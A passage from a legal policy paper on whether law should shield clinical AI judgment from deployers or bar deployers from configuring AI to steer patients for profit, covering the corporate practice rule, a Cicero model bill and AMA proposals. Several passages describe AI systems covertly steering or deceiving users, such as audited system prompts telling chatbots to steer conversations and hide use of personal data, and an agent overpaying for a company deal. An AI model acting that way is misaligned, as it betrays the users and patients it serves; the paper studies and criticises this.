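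## Should an AI system's judgment be protected from its deployer?

The flight and payday loan experiments give lawmakers a reason to restrain deployers, but not necessarily to copy the corporate practice rule, which protects a clinician's judgment from a company. Judges in the 1930s assumed that the adviser was a person when they justified that rule. They argued that a company can't hold a medical licence, that an employed clinician has divided loyalties, and that the pursuit of profit can override the patient's interest.

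### Do the old reasons apply to software?

The argument from licensing applies poorly to AI systems. Patients know from a doctor's licence that someone has examined the doctor, and the state can take the licence away. KevinMD's *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack* (2026), an opinion article, describes doctors' authority as "conditional and revocable". Neither an AI system nor the head-office employee who writes its instructions has such authority. The argument is therefore a reason to distrust both, and it supports banning autonomous clinical AI at least as strongly as protecting it.

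This would change if states licensed AI systems. KevinMD notes that several commentators want autonomous systems to pass standardised examinations and begin work under supervision. A licence would cover only the system the state had tested. If a triage service passed and its deployer then told it to prefer the company's own clinics, patients would be using a system nobody had examined. The state would then have a good reason to restrict changes to a licensed system's instructions, including well-meant ones.

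Divided loyalty is more complicated. Unlike the dentists in *Parker*, an AI system has no salary or job to lose. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, argue that it could therefore be more loyal than a human professional, because it presumably has no interests of its own. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more cautious. He sees limited but growing evidence that AI systems pursue something like self-interest, and he points out that for-profit companies develop the most advanced ones. Even a system with no interests of its own might therefore not serve the user.

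The same lack of self-interest makes a system easier to use against a patient. A doctor with divided loyalties still owes some loyalty to the patient. If a chain tells fifty doctors to send everyone with knee pain to its own imaging centre, some will comply, some will comply only when the centre is convenient, a few will refuse, and one may call the medical board. If the chain uses a single AI system instead, every patient gets advice from the same model under the same instruction. Software would follow a commercial instruction more uniformly than doctors would, but this is only a reasonable guess, because the flight experiments had no human staff for comparison.

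The usual remedies for disloyalty don't work on software either. A doctor may resist an improper order for fear of losing her licence, but a fine doesn't deter a program, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that programming an AI to care about its own resources would create the same conflicts of interest that the law is meant to solve.

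The concern about profit applies to AI almost unchanged, since a patient could still get an unnecessary scan. If it made no difference in *Pacific Health* how the company paid its doctors, it is hard to see why replacing them with software would remove the danger.

A commercial interest may be harder to remove from an AI system than from a human adviser. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, observes that a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice. But a company that trains an assistant to keep users engaged builds its own interest into the process that produces the answers. A clinical model trained to increase revenue would have the same problem, which would be harder to fix than a system prompt instruction that can easily be deleted.

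### Why patients might need this protection

Patients can't check for self-serving instructions themselves, because companies rarely publish their system prompts. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited prompts from 88 commercial AI products and found that 34 products had at least one instruction that worked against users. One prompt had the chatbot "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction" without the user asking. Another told the model to use people's personal information subtly and never reveal that it was doing so. An AI model proposed which instructions were problematic, trained reviewers screened its proposals, and an instruction counted only if three experts all agreed.

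These figures don't show that 39% of AI products steer their users for profit. The prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts, which may not be typical, and the audit was not about medicine. One recurring problem was that coding assistants and other automated tools acted without asking the user first, which is different from steering users for profit. The auditors also excluded instructions essential to a product's basic function, because they regarded these as design decisions. A pharmacy might describe an instruction to recommend its own shops the same way, so an audit like this one could miss some of the steering that matters most in health care.

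Publishing the instructions would help. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, found that people consistently want more transparency and control. But Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone would protect anyone. They expect companies to hide their conflicts of interest in terms of use that nobody reads, or to announce them so often that people dismiss the warnings, as they do with European privacy notices. A patient in pain is unlikely to read more carefully, and even one who does may not know whether the treatment the company favours is a bad choice.

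Another argument for protection is that one change can affect every patient at once. A manager who wants to change the referrals of 200 doctors has to influence 200 people, whereas a deployer can edit one prompt. Kolt cites the point that a single AI platform could interact with billions of people. That reach is just as useful for good changes, since a hospital that discovers a dosing error can correct it everywhere the same afternoon, which it could not do with its doctors' habits. The scale of the risk is a reason to police self-serving changes, but not to make all changes difficult.

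When the judgment comes from an AI system, there is also no colleague to object. Much of the evidence in the disputes over medical practices came from people who resisted. The ousted owner in *Art Center* went to court, and 41 clinicians in Eugene refused to work for ApolloMD. A model may decline an instruction, as Claude 4.5 Opus did with the payday loans, but it won't sue the company or testify at a hearing. The deployer can switch to a model that complies, much as a management company can replace an uncooperative owner, but replacing a model leaves no dismissed person with a grievance to take to a regulator.

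### The case against, and how well it holds up

A deployer has to be able to correct its system and switch it off. If the law protected the system's judgment as it protects a doctor's, a hospital that overrode a dangerous recommendation might have to defend itself against a charge of interference. That would be absurd, so the law cannot simply forbid deployers to interfere with the system.

A law could still address the deployer's reasons for changing a system. Lange would let companies change their systems to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect vulnerable people, as long as they disclose the change and safety is the actual reason for it. Because a company can invent a safety reason, Lange wants companies to record why they make each significant change, so that outsiders can review the explanation later. A company could still write a misleading record, but it would have to do so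 before it knew what an investigator would ask.

Protecting the system's judgment might also give companies an excuse when something goes wrong. Responsibility normally follows control, and a deployer that was barred from interfering with the system's judgment could reasonably ask why it should pay for the mistakes. Air Canada tried a version of this defence and lost, after its chatbot misinformed a customer and the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) find the argument predictable and warn that the more the law treats software as independent, the more companies will use that independence to limit their liability.

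This objection seems right and is a strong reason to leave control with the deployer. A company that keeps the power to rewrite the instructions can't easily blame the system for following them. Lin and colleagues describe a case in Shanghai in which a court sent two developers to prison for writing system prompts that made a companion app produce prohibited content. They read the ruling as placing legal responsibility on whoever controls the prompt. The ruling has no authority in an American court, but it is an example of judges holding the people who configured the software responsible for what it produced.

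The system's judgment may also have been poor to begin with. The models in the *Nature Health* study favoured well-known drug brands without being told to. A hospital that told its system to prefer cheaper equivalents would be interfering with the model's judgment, but it would also be helping its patients. Comparing a system's advice with and without an instruction can show how much the instruction changed the advice, but someone still has to judge which version is medically better.

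A ban on self-serving instructions would leave a different gap, because a deployer can profit from a model's bad default without writing any instructions. Suppose a chain learns that its model orders too many scans, and leaves the problem alone because it owns the scanners. Lange discusses a similar case in which a company trains its assistant on user satisfaction, an imperfect measure of what is good for people. He treats this as a question of competence at first, but as disloyalty if the company knows about a failure and leaves it uncorrected because the correction would reduce engagement. By the same reasoning, the chain would be at fault once it knew about the excess scans and did nothing because it profited from them.

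The objection with the longest history is that the rule would shelter doctors from competition and make care harder to get. Monnich's proposal for internet medicine had that drawback. A ban on steering could avoid it by governing how a company uses its system rather than who may offer one. A fair ban would have to apply equally to doctors who own their practices, since a surgeon can profit from a slanted recommendation as easily as an investor can.

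Protecting an AI system's judgment would still require companies to keep records and pay for tests, which a large chain could afford more easily than a rural clinic. Some services are free because advertisers pay for them. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) responds to complaints about feasibility by noting that law firms and medical offices could have made the same complaints, yet they operate under such duties. That is true but not entirely reassuring, because professional care is also expensive and often hard to get.

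Aguirre and colleagues suggest that a company should be able to earn money from people's use of its assistant, but not from what the assistant does for them. This approach doesn't depend on policing every recommendation. The company could charge a subscription, for instance, or include the assistant in the price of another product. On this principle, a prescription service should charge the same whether it approves or refuses a renewal. They concede that people with less money might then find such assistants harder to afford, which is a serious drawback if the purpose is to widen access to care.

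Existing law may be enough. Federal prosecutors punished Practice Fusion without a new statute, and Aguirre and colleagues think consumer protection agencies could treat a system as deceptive if it appears to work for its users while secretly serving someone else. That approach may be the best tool now available against hidden steering, but it is weaker once a company discloses its preference in the small print. Kickback law applies only where someone pays for the influence.

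Malpractice law usually requires an injury, and an overpriced but competent scan may not cause one. Chambers adds that courts have not settled whether harm from AI falls under malpractice or product liability. Fiduciary law, which governs people such as trustees who must act in someone else's interest, is stricter. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from. She has broken her duty even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest affected the decision. A similar duty on deployers would cover the conflicts of interest that are hardest to challenge through an injured patient's lawsuit.

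### Shielding the system or limiting the deployer

A law could provide this protection in two ways. It could *shield the system* by forbidding the deployer to interfere with the AI's clinical judgment, as the old rule does for a doctor's. Or it could *limit the deployer*, leaving the company in full control of the system but forbidding it to use that control for its own benefit at the patient's expense.

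Boss's control test for medical practices goes part of the way towards the second approach. But every deployer controls its system, so a law on AI has to address how the deployer uses that control. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill, similarly prohibits "algorithmic steering for financial benefit".

Four instructions that a deployer might plausibly write show how the approaches differ.

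| Instruction | Shield the system | Limit the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow our safety protocol | Forbidden without a special exception | Lawful if safety is the real reason |
| Stay within this formulary | Forbidden if it excludes a suitable drug | Depends on how the deployer chose the list |
| Prefer our pharmacy | Possibly lawful, because the treatment is the same | Forbidden if it leaves the patient worse off |
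| Do not mention a rival's treatment | Forbidden | Forbidden if the treatment is a relevant option |

A safety protocol might require the system to send anyone with crushing chest pain to an emergency department, whatever the model concludes. A law shielding the model's judgment would block this rule, which saves lives. Legislators could write an exception for safety, but they would then have to decide what counts as safety, which would again require examining the deployer's reasons. A protocol that sent every patient with a swollen knee for an urgent scan at the company's own centre would need particularly close examination.

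A formulary is a list of the drugs that a hospital stocks or an insurer covers. Suppose two drugs work equally well for a patient. One costs the patient $10 and the other costs $40, but the deployer receives a $15 rebate on the $40 drug. A deployer that lists only the $10 drug saves the patient money, while one that lists only the $40 drug collects the rebate at the patient's expense. Both could use the same system prompt, telling the AI system to recommend only drugs on the list, so an investigator would have to look at the prices and rebates to tell them apart.

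Real formularies are often harder to judge. An insurer that excludes an expensive drug may keep premiums down for everyone, while one patient goes without the drug that would suit them best. A sensible limit would let the deployer keep its list but require the system to tell patients that the list exists and when a drug outside it might be better for them. They could then ask for an exception or pay for the drug themselves.

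Protecting the AI system's judgment might not prevent the pharmacy instruction. If the system has already chosen the right drug, the deployer could argue that the choice of pharmacy isn't a clinical judgment. A limit on the deployer would avoid that argument, because the only test would be whether the company had put its own interest first. If its pharmacy charged $20 more for the same drug, it would be fairly clear that the company had done so.

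The right rule is less clear if the company's pharmacy is just as cheap and convenient as any other. On a strict view of loyalty, the conflict of interest is wrong even if the patient is no worse off. A more practical law might let the system favor the company's pharmacy if it disclosed this and the patient could easily choose another. The federal rules on in-house referrals already make an exception for patients who prefer another provider.

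An instruction to hide a rival's treatment is the easiest to condemn, and federal law already restricts similar instructions to people. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bars an organisation that runs a private Medicare plan from stopping health professionals from advising patients about their treatment options, which includes giving them enough information to choose among "all relevant treatment options". The rule covers only health professionals, so it probably wouldn't apply to an insurer's own chatbot. But it is hard to justify letting an insurer order software to keep quiet about a treatment when it can't give a nurse the same order.

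Limiting the deployer gives better results than shielding the system on all four instructions, but it is harder to enforce. To shield the system, a regulator would, in principle, only have to show that the deployer had overridden it. Limiting the deployer would also require showing whose interest the instruction served, which means investigating prices, ownership and the available alternatives. That extra work seems worthwhile, because a shield would prohibit the safety protocol and might still allow the pharmacy instruction.

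### Whom should a loyal AI serve?

Most of the scholarship on AI loyalty concerns general assistants and shopping agents, not medicine. Aguirre and colleagues wrote with assistants such as Siri and Alexa in mind. They want designers to remove clear conflicts of interest, tell users about any that remain, and make the system's goals open to users or auditors. The system would serve its user, but not regardless of the harm to others. In an example they take from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a man has accidentally agreed to dine with both his wife and the secretary-general on his wedding anniversary, and his AI solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They respond that a loyal assistant should reflect its user's consideration for other people, and that some minimum consideration should be compulsory.

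Drawing on the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, Kolt suggests that AI agents should have to disclose facts that might create a conflict of interest. He also raises the possibility of a presumption of *disloyalty*, under which an agent would have to explain how its actions promoted the user's interests. In health care, a state could place that burden on the deployer, as Tennessee does with hospitals that restrict their doctors' referrals. This would help with the enforcement problem, because the deployer knows why it wrote the instruction and what it earns from the result.

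Erickson argues that a company takes on duties when it designs a chatbot to behave like an adviser. Critics might reply that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and that nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson answers that hammers don't offer personal guidance, and that the duties can in any case rest on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot. He says the company should disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or have the system decline to advise. He would require disclosure whenever a reasonable person would consider the system compromised by its owner's finances or politics.

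Lange also places the duty on companies, and his account fits the division between developers and deployers particularly well because whoever controls a feature of the system owes the duty for that feature. A developer would answer for how it trained the model, and a clinic chain for the instructions it added. Lange is stricter than Erickson about conflicts of interest. He would require a company to eliminate a conflict if it can, and otherwise to keep it from influencing the system. If it can do neither, it would have to stop the activity. A clinic chain that keeps its imaging centre, for example, might prevent that influence by having staff with no stake in the centre's revenue write the referral instructions.

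Part of Lange's theory suits medicine less well. He thinks a company can wrong its users by changing an assistant for their own good without their authorisation, even if the company is right about what is good for them. Someone who has spent months customising a writing assistant may have a fair complaint about such a change. But patients generally expect medical advice to change with the evidence, and a clinic shouldn't need their permission to stop its system from recommending a treatment that no longer seems to work. Lange also sets aside open models that users run themselves, and his theory is mainly about relationships that develop over weeks or months. A single consultation about a knee might not qualify, although he counts sensitive advice as a reason to impose the duty.

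These writers generally assume that the user is the person who needs protection. In medicine, the user is often a doctor. A system loyal to a surgeon who owns a clinic might help the surgeon sell more operations. The caregivers in the study by Mishra and colleagues were also users, and some asked for care that would have been worse for the patient. A clinical duty of loyalty would have to be owed to the patient, even when someone else is using the system.

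The sharpest disagreement is over system prompts. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a shopper who asks an AI agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The shopper may never learn about the lost $25. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai trace the problem to models that give the company's instructions priority over the user's. They want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user unless that would mean breaking the law.

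In their later article, Desai and Riedl acknowledge that this priority also lets a company stop users from obtaining defamatory or otherwise harmful material. They suggest that models may need to learn when to put the user first and when to put someone else first. They also discuss OpenAI's example of a shop assistant that declines to help a customer buy a competitor's product, and say that an AI agent in that role would legally be acting for the shop, not the customer. Most customers would understand that, but patients who consult a clinic's AI are likely to think it is acting for them.

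Lange's approach does not change the order of priority but regulates the people who write the instructions. Lin and colleagues would have independent auditors review system prompts in confidence before companies use them. They accept some reasons for secrecy as legitimate, such as protecting designs and preventing attacks. Aguirre and colleagues would make a system's goals transparent to users or auditors, which might mean publishing more than Lin and colleagues would require.

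A legal duty on the deployer is a better foundation than model training or prompt audits because it would apply however the deployer steered the model. Training models to be loyal would give patients some protection even if no regulator read the prompt, but only if the deployer chose such a model. Prompt audits would miss steering done outside the prompt. Training and audits could still serve as further safeguards.

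## How could the protection be written into law?

The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act*, a model bill from January 2026, would impose a duty of loyalty on companies that deploy certain kinds of clinical AI and, in return, license those companies as health care providers. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the institute, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

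### A licence in exchange for loyalty

Under the act, a state would license a company, not a doctor or a piece of software. The company's AI could then diagnose and treat patients and prescribe drugs other than controlled substances. Some licences would require a clinician to supervise the AI and be able to step in. Others would let the AI handle individual cases without a clinician.

The corporate practice rule prevents this, so the act waives it, but only as far as a company needs to hold the licence and bill for its AI's services. The rule still applies to human clinicians, and the waiver does not allow anyone to control their judgment. In place of the rule, a company with either kind of licence owes each patient a "professional duty of loyalty" and must act "solely in the best clinical interest of the patient".

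This duty limits the deploying company but does not shield the AI system, which the company may correct or switch off at any time. The company breaches the duty if, for its own financial benefit or an affiliate's, it configures the software to pass over a similar and clinically appropriate option that offers the patient better value, coordination or efficiency. For example, it would be in breach if it configured the software to prescribe a $40 drug that earns it a rebate when an equally good drug costs $10. The new statutes in Oregon, California and Vermont contain nothing this direct.

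But the duty leaves out much of clinical AI. It applies only to licence holders, and software that only gives advice needs no licence unless the patient's condition is critical or time-sensitive. The clinic chain's home service in the opening example only gives advice, and a sore knee is rarely an emergency, so the chain could set the service to favour its own imaging centre without breaking the act. It would need a licence only once the service began ordering scans itself. Practice Fusion's opioid alerts would probably have been exempt too, because a doctor made the final decision. Advisory software that guides emergency care does need a licence, but the duty of loyalty still doesn't cover it, though the act's rules on advertising and affiliates do.

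### What changed after January

By August the bill had a new name and mostly weaker safeguards. Version 2.0, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), has the same section on loyalty as the draft from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators. ALEC posts drafts for its members to debate, and a draft becomes official ALEC policy only if the legislators on its board approve it.

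| Provision | January 2026 | August 2026 and ALEC's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an affiliate | Disclose the financial link and show at least two unaffiliated alternatives, where available | Disclose the financial link |
| Nudging patients to ask for a drug or optional service | Banned if financial gain is the sole purpose | No specific ban |
| Stored copies of the system | Weights, decision logic and prompts of every version | The same, except for third-party components the company can't access |
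| Altering or deleting stored copies | Expressly banned after notice of an investigation | Expressly banned for two years |
| Who grants licences | An independent board of eleven | A state licensing official, with advice from a board of nine |

Version 2.1 followed on 25 September. According to Nonalgorithmic, it keeps the company licence, a cap on some damages, legal protection for each company's medical director, and a two-thirds vote for new restrictions.

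Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one. The text from the Iowa Legislature defines an AI provider in almost the same words as the model bill. These two failures are weak evidence about the idea's prospects, because most bills on health care AI fail. Tanner reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 in the first half of 2026, of which 33 had become law by the end of July. Nonalgorithmic expects more legislatures to consider AI licences in 2027.

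### What the safeguards would catch

The advertising ban covers paid content, sponsored results and other companies' marketing during a consultation. It would stop a drug company from buying a place in the answer a patient reads. It might not cover an advert in the model's input, as in the Mount Sinai study, because the patient would see only the advert's effect. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a company that promotes its own imaging centre, since nobody has paid for the promotion. The January ban on nudging covered some of these cases, but a company could nearly always get around it by naming a purpose besides financial gain.

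A separate clause bars a company from using "weights, biases, or prompt engineering" to prefer an affiliated pharmacy, specialist or manufacturer, unless the preference has an objectively verifiable advantage for the patient. Lower costs, faster treatment and better outcomes all count, as does "enhanced convenience through vertical integration". Including convenience could make the clause ineffective, because almost any company can say that its own pharmacy is convenient for its patients.

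If the company does recommend an affiliate, it can satisfy its duty of loyalty by clearly disclosing the financial link at that moment. Disclosure would satisfy the duty even if the company's pharmacy charged $20 more than another for the same drug, although a regulator could argue that the separate limit on preferring affiliates still applies. The January text was better here because the two alternatives helped the patient act on the disclosure. A patient who learns only that the company owns the pharmacy still has to find another one and compare prices.

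The act also requires each company to keep, for two years, an unalterable copy of every version of the system it deploys. The copy must include the prompts and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. An investigator could then replay a consultation with and without a suspicious instruction and compare the results.

The exemption for third-party models makes this much harder. Some exemption is reasonable, because a clinic chain that rents a general-purpose model has no access to the weights and can't copy them. The chain must still keep its own prompts, which is where an investigator would look first. But a developer may change or retire the model within months, and after that nobody can replay the consultation. A stricter draft could require the chain to use a developer that keeps old versions available for testing, or at least to store the answers its patients received.

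Two years may also be too short a time to keep the stored copies. If a company closes, the act requires it to carry insurance for a year beyond the time limit on malpractice suits. In a state with a two-year limit, the insurance would last three years, but the company could delete the copies after two.

### Auditing where prescriptions go

The act lets the regulator look for steering in a service's results without first reading its prompts. The regulator may compare the regional average with how often the service recommends an affiliate. If the service's rate is "significantly higher", the law presumes unlawful steering, and the company must show from its stored copies that it had a good reason.

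Suppose an AI service sends 62% of its prescriptions to a pharmacy it owns, while the region's other prescribers send that pharmacy 10% of theirs. If the service writes 5% of the region's prescriptions, the regional average is 12.6% (0.05 × 62 + 0.95 × 10).

| Service's share of the region's prescriptions | Regional average | Gap between the service and the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 49.4 points |
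| 20% | 20.4% | 41.6 points |
| 50% | 36.0% | 26.0 points |
| 80% | 51.6% | 10.4 points |
| 95% | 59.4% | 2.6 points |

The service does the same thing in every row. As it grows, its own prescriptions raise the average, so the test is weakest against the company that can affect the most patients.

How much this matters depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. A statistician might call a gap significant if chance is unlikely to explain it. In a sample of 10,000 prescriptions, chance would rarely move the service's rate by more than about one point, so even the gap in the last row would count. But a court could read the word to mean "by a lot", and a company with 80% of the market would then have a decent argument that 10.4 points was not much.

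The remedy is to compare the service with an average that excludes its own prescriptions. The gap would then stay at 52 points however large the service became. The act already allows this by letting the regulator choose other benchmarks, but a careful draft would require it. Even then, the comparison would become less reliable if the service wrote nearly all the prescriptions, since the few remaining prescribers might have unusual patients.

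A large gap does not prove steering. A pharmacy that delivers overnight might win 62% of the prescriptions without any steering, and the company is in the best position to show that. The problem is that the act accepts "convenience" as an answer here too.

The audit also misses unnecessary care because it measures where patients go, not whether they needed to go. Suppose doctors order 300 scans for every 1,000 patients with knee pain, 30 of them at the company's imaging centre. The AI service orders 600 scans for the same number of patients, 60 of them at the centre. Both send 10% of their scans there, so the audit finds no difference, although the centre gets twice as many scans from the AI. To catch this, a regulator would have to compare how many scans the system orders with and without the company's instructions.

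### Payment, liability and the two-thirds vote

The act tries to remove one reason for steering by changing how AI providers earn money. By default, they would receive a fixed sum per patient or payment tied to results, not a fee for each service. The Cicero Institute argues in its summary, also called *The AI Clinical Services Act*, that companies would then profit from keeping patients healthy instead of running more tests. That should help reduce needless scans, though a fixed sum can also reward a company for ordering too few. The clause is among the rules for state health programmes, so it may not cover patients who pay for themselves, as Doctronic's do.

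The act requires each company whose AI acts alone or under supervision to appoint a licensed physician as medical director, who oversees the system's clinical scope, safety protocols and quality checks. The director is not considered to be practising medicine in individual consultations and isn't automatically liable for what the AI does. This is fair, since a doctor can't review thousands of consultations a day. But the company could end up paying the director mainly for the use of their name, as management companies do with nominal owners, because the act gives the director no veto over commercial instructions and no protection from dismissal for objecting to one. The company might even argue that the corporate practice rule does not protect the director's judgment, because the director is not practising medicine.

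During the provisional period, which normally lasts at least two years in the August version, the state would cap damages for pain, suffering and other non-economic harm. The cap does not limit compensation for financial losses. It also does not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct, and deliberate steering could well be wilful. The bigger obstacle for a steered patient is that a loss of $20 or $30 isn't worth a lawsuit. The act also does not clearly let patients sue for disloyalty alone, although it provides that treatment by a licensed AI creates a professional duty and civil liability under state law.

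The two-thirds rule applies to any regulation that materially restricts what licensed AI providers may do or creates a new barrier to entering the market. In the August version, six of the nine board members must approve such a regulation, so four can block it. The governor appoints all nine members. Four must be licensed health professionals, four must have expertise in fields such as health technology or patient safety, and one represents the public.

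The institute presents this as protection against professions that want to limit competition, and the AMA's history gives that worry some basis. But the regulator must also show substantial evidence of a "patient-safety risk", and sending patients to a safe but overpriced pharmacy may not create one. The act might therefore prevent a state from tightening its rules on steering.

### The AMA would authorise a function

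The AMA has taken a different approach. In March 2026 the AMA (2026) received a proposed resolution that cited the Cicero bill and called for a model law against independent licences for AI "providers". In October it published a governance framework that also uses the word "licensure". Nonalgorithmic points out that a footnote defines the word as permission for a system to operate "in a defined clinical capacity", not to practise medicine. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, the framework addresses which tasks an AI agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable.

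Under this approach, a state could authorise software to renew prescriptions for blood pressure drugs but not to treat depression, without making its owner a health care provider. The state might not need to waive the corporate practice rule, provided a physician was still responsible for the care. The authorisation could also specify the configuration the state had tested, so a company would need approval before adding a commercial instruction.

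The AMA's liability brief followed on 29 October. It divides responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can shift the cost of one company's mistakes to another.

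This division fits the clinic chain case well, because head office would be liable for the referral instruction it wrote and the doctor who trusted the software would not take all the blame. But liability usually requires an injury, so the brief's approach would do little about an overpriced scan.

Utah is considering a similar division. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill for 2027 that the state's AI office posted on 24 November. Under the draft, if a system acts before a clinician reviews its decision, anyone with the "authority or practical ability" to configure or direct it could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider would. An injured patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. The draft would also protect clinicians from their employer's AI by stopping hospitals from making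 staff use an AI tool as a condition of employment. It would do no more than the AMA's brief to help a patient who is overcharged.

### A direct extension of the rule

A state doesn't have to license AI providers in order to demand loyalty from them. It could leave its present law on who may offer clinical AI alone and add a ban on steering to the corporate practice rule. The central clause might read:

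> A deployer may not configure a clinical AI system so that its advice about a patient favours the financial interest of the deployer, its affiliates or anyone who pays them, to the patient's detriment.

**Covered systems.** The clause should apply to any system that gives advice about a particular patient, whether the patient or a clinician reads it, and however minor the condition. This would include the knee service and Practice Fusion's alerts. It would not cover general health information, or scheduling and billing software that doesn't influence care. "Deployer" should include everyone with practical power to configure the system, as in Utah's draft, and there should be no exception for hospitals, nonprofits or doctors who own their practices.

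The law should cover software that advises doctors because doctors have reasons to follow it even when they have doubts. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic cites, 652 adults judged a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who overrules software that recommends a scan may fear the same reaction from a jury, and can't tell whether the recommendation came from medical evidence or from the company that deployed the software.

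**Barred instructions.** "Configure" should cover writing prompts and choosing the model, documents, training data, alert thresholds and booking tools. "At the patient's expense" should include worse care, a higher price and hiding a relevant option. The rule should also cover a company that leaves a known fault in its system because the fault is profitable.

The law could still allow a company to favour its own pharmacy or imaging centre if the patient would be no worse off. The company would have to disclose the affiliation and offer two unaffiliated alternatives, as in Cicero's January text. If a test showed that an instruction had moved patients towards something the company sells, the company would have to justify the instruction, as Tennessee hospitals must justify restrictions on referrals.

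**Permitted safety controls.** A deployer must remain free to switch the system off, correct mistakes, follow clinical guidelines and limit the subjects the system discusses, and should never need permission to do so in an emergency. The law could protect any change the deployer made for a genuine clinical, legal or security reason and recorded at the time. If the change also raised revenue, as a lower threshold for booking visits might, the law could require approval from a clinician whose pay did not depend on the result. A formulary would be lawful if the deployer chose the drugs for their medical value and cost to patients and the system disclosed the list's limits.

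The deployer should keep every version of the parts of the AI system it can change, with the date, author and reason for each change, for as long as patients can sue. It should also keep the advice the system gave to patients and clinicians. Regulators could inspect prompts in confidence. States can't rely on federal disclosure instead because, according to Nonalgorithmic, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose how predictive tools work and perform, starting on 28 December.

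**Who may sue.** The attorney general should be able to sue the deployer directly, because there is usually no medical licence for a board to revoke. Patients also need a private right of action that doesn't depend on proving a large loss. Suppose a company overcharges 20,000 patients by $30 each. It gains $600,000, but no patient will hire a lawyer over $30. If the law fixed damages at $500 a patient, the company could owe $10 million.

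That formula might deter a large chain, but it could ruin a rural clinic that had misunderstood the rule. The law could impose the fixed sum only for knowing violations and require refunds for the rest. It should also protect employees who report a self-serving instruction, since they may be the only people outside management who have read it.

A direct extension would cover far more patients than the Cicero act, and it would not require a state to decide first whether AI should practise medicine. It would also have fewer supporters, because companies might accept a duty of loyalty in exchange for a valuable licence, but this version offers them nothing in return. Cicero's definition of disloyal configuration is good enough to reuse, and a legislature could adopt it without the waiver, the damages cap or the two-thirds vote.

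### Could federal law or free speech doctrine block it?

Federal device law threatens the Cicero licence more than it threatens a ban on steering. The act describes autonomous clinical AI as a professional service, not a federally regulated device. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026) says companies could deploy such systems without waiting years for federal clearance. But a state can't exempt a product from a federal statute by calling it a service, and the act itself says it authorises nothing that federal law expressly prohibits. A 2025 House bill is safer because it would let AI prescribe only with both state authorisation and FDA approval, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).

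Federal law also bars states from adding certain requirements on the safety or effectiveness of medical devices. A company with an approved device could argue that a state therefore may not dictate the device's instructions. The state would answer that its rule concerns whose financial interest the advice serves, which the FDA does not review. That answer seems strong, but it would be weaker if the state demanded changes to how the device reached a diagnosis.

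Congress could override state AI laws more broadly. Cooley notes that an early version of a 2025 budget law would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years, but Congress removed the ban before passing the law. The White House returned to the idea in a March 2026 legislative framework, according to AGG's *Key Impacts of the 2026 National AI Legislative Framework on Healthcare*. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* describes the Great American AI Act, a June draft from two members of Congress, which would override state laws on the *development* of AI models.

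The June wording would probably leave room for a rule on how a clinic chain writes its prompts, but it could override a duty on the developer that trained the model. A deployer that retrained a model on its own records might claim to be a developer too. The state therefore has a practical reason to base its rule on the use of AI in patient care, which states have long regulated. Tanner reports that, as of November 2026, the country had no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI. State law would in any case have little effect on private Medicare plans.

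Free speech doctrine is the least predictable obstacle. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected speech early in a case against Character Technologies. If they are speech, a deployer could rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the use of prescribing records for drug marketing. The law singled out marketing while allowing other uses of the same records, and a ban on commercially motivated advice might look similar.

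States have good replies to a free-speech challenge. The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech, and a patient who takes self-serving advice for impartial medical advice has been misled. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech in general as less protected, but it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech, as malpractice law already does when it penalises bad advice.

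A ban on *hidden* steering therefore has a good chance of surviving a court challenge. A ban on preferences that the company truthfully disclosed would be harder to defend, even if the patient ended up paying more. Legislators could put the two bans in separate clauses, so that a court could strike down the second and leave the first in force.

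## Would the protection survive the workarounds used against the older rule?

Management companies rarely broke the corporate practice rule openly. They found a licensed owner, wrote contracts around that owner, and complied on paper. A deployer's lawyers will know this history, so this section tests each old technique against the two proposals: the direct extension of the rule, which bans steering, and the Cicero Institute's licensing act.

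| Old workaround | AI equivalent | Clause that answers it | Proof an enforcer needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
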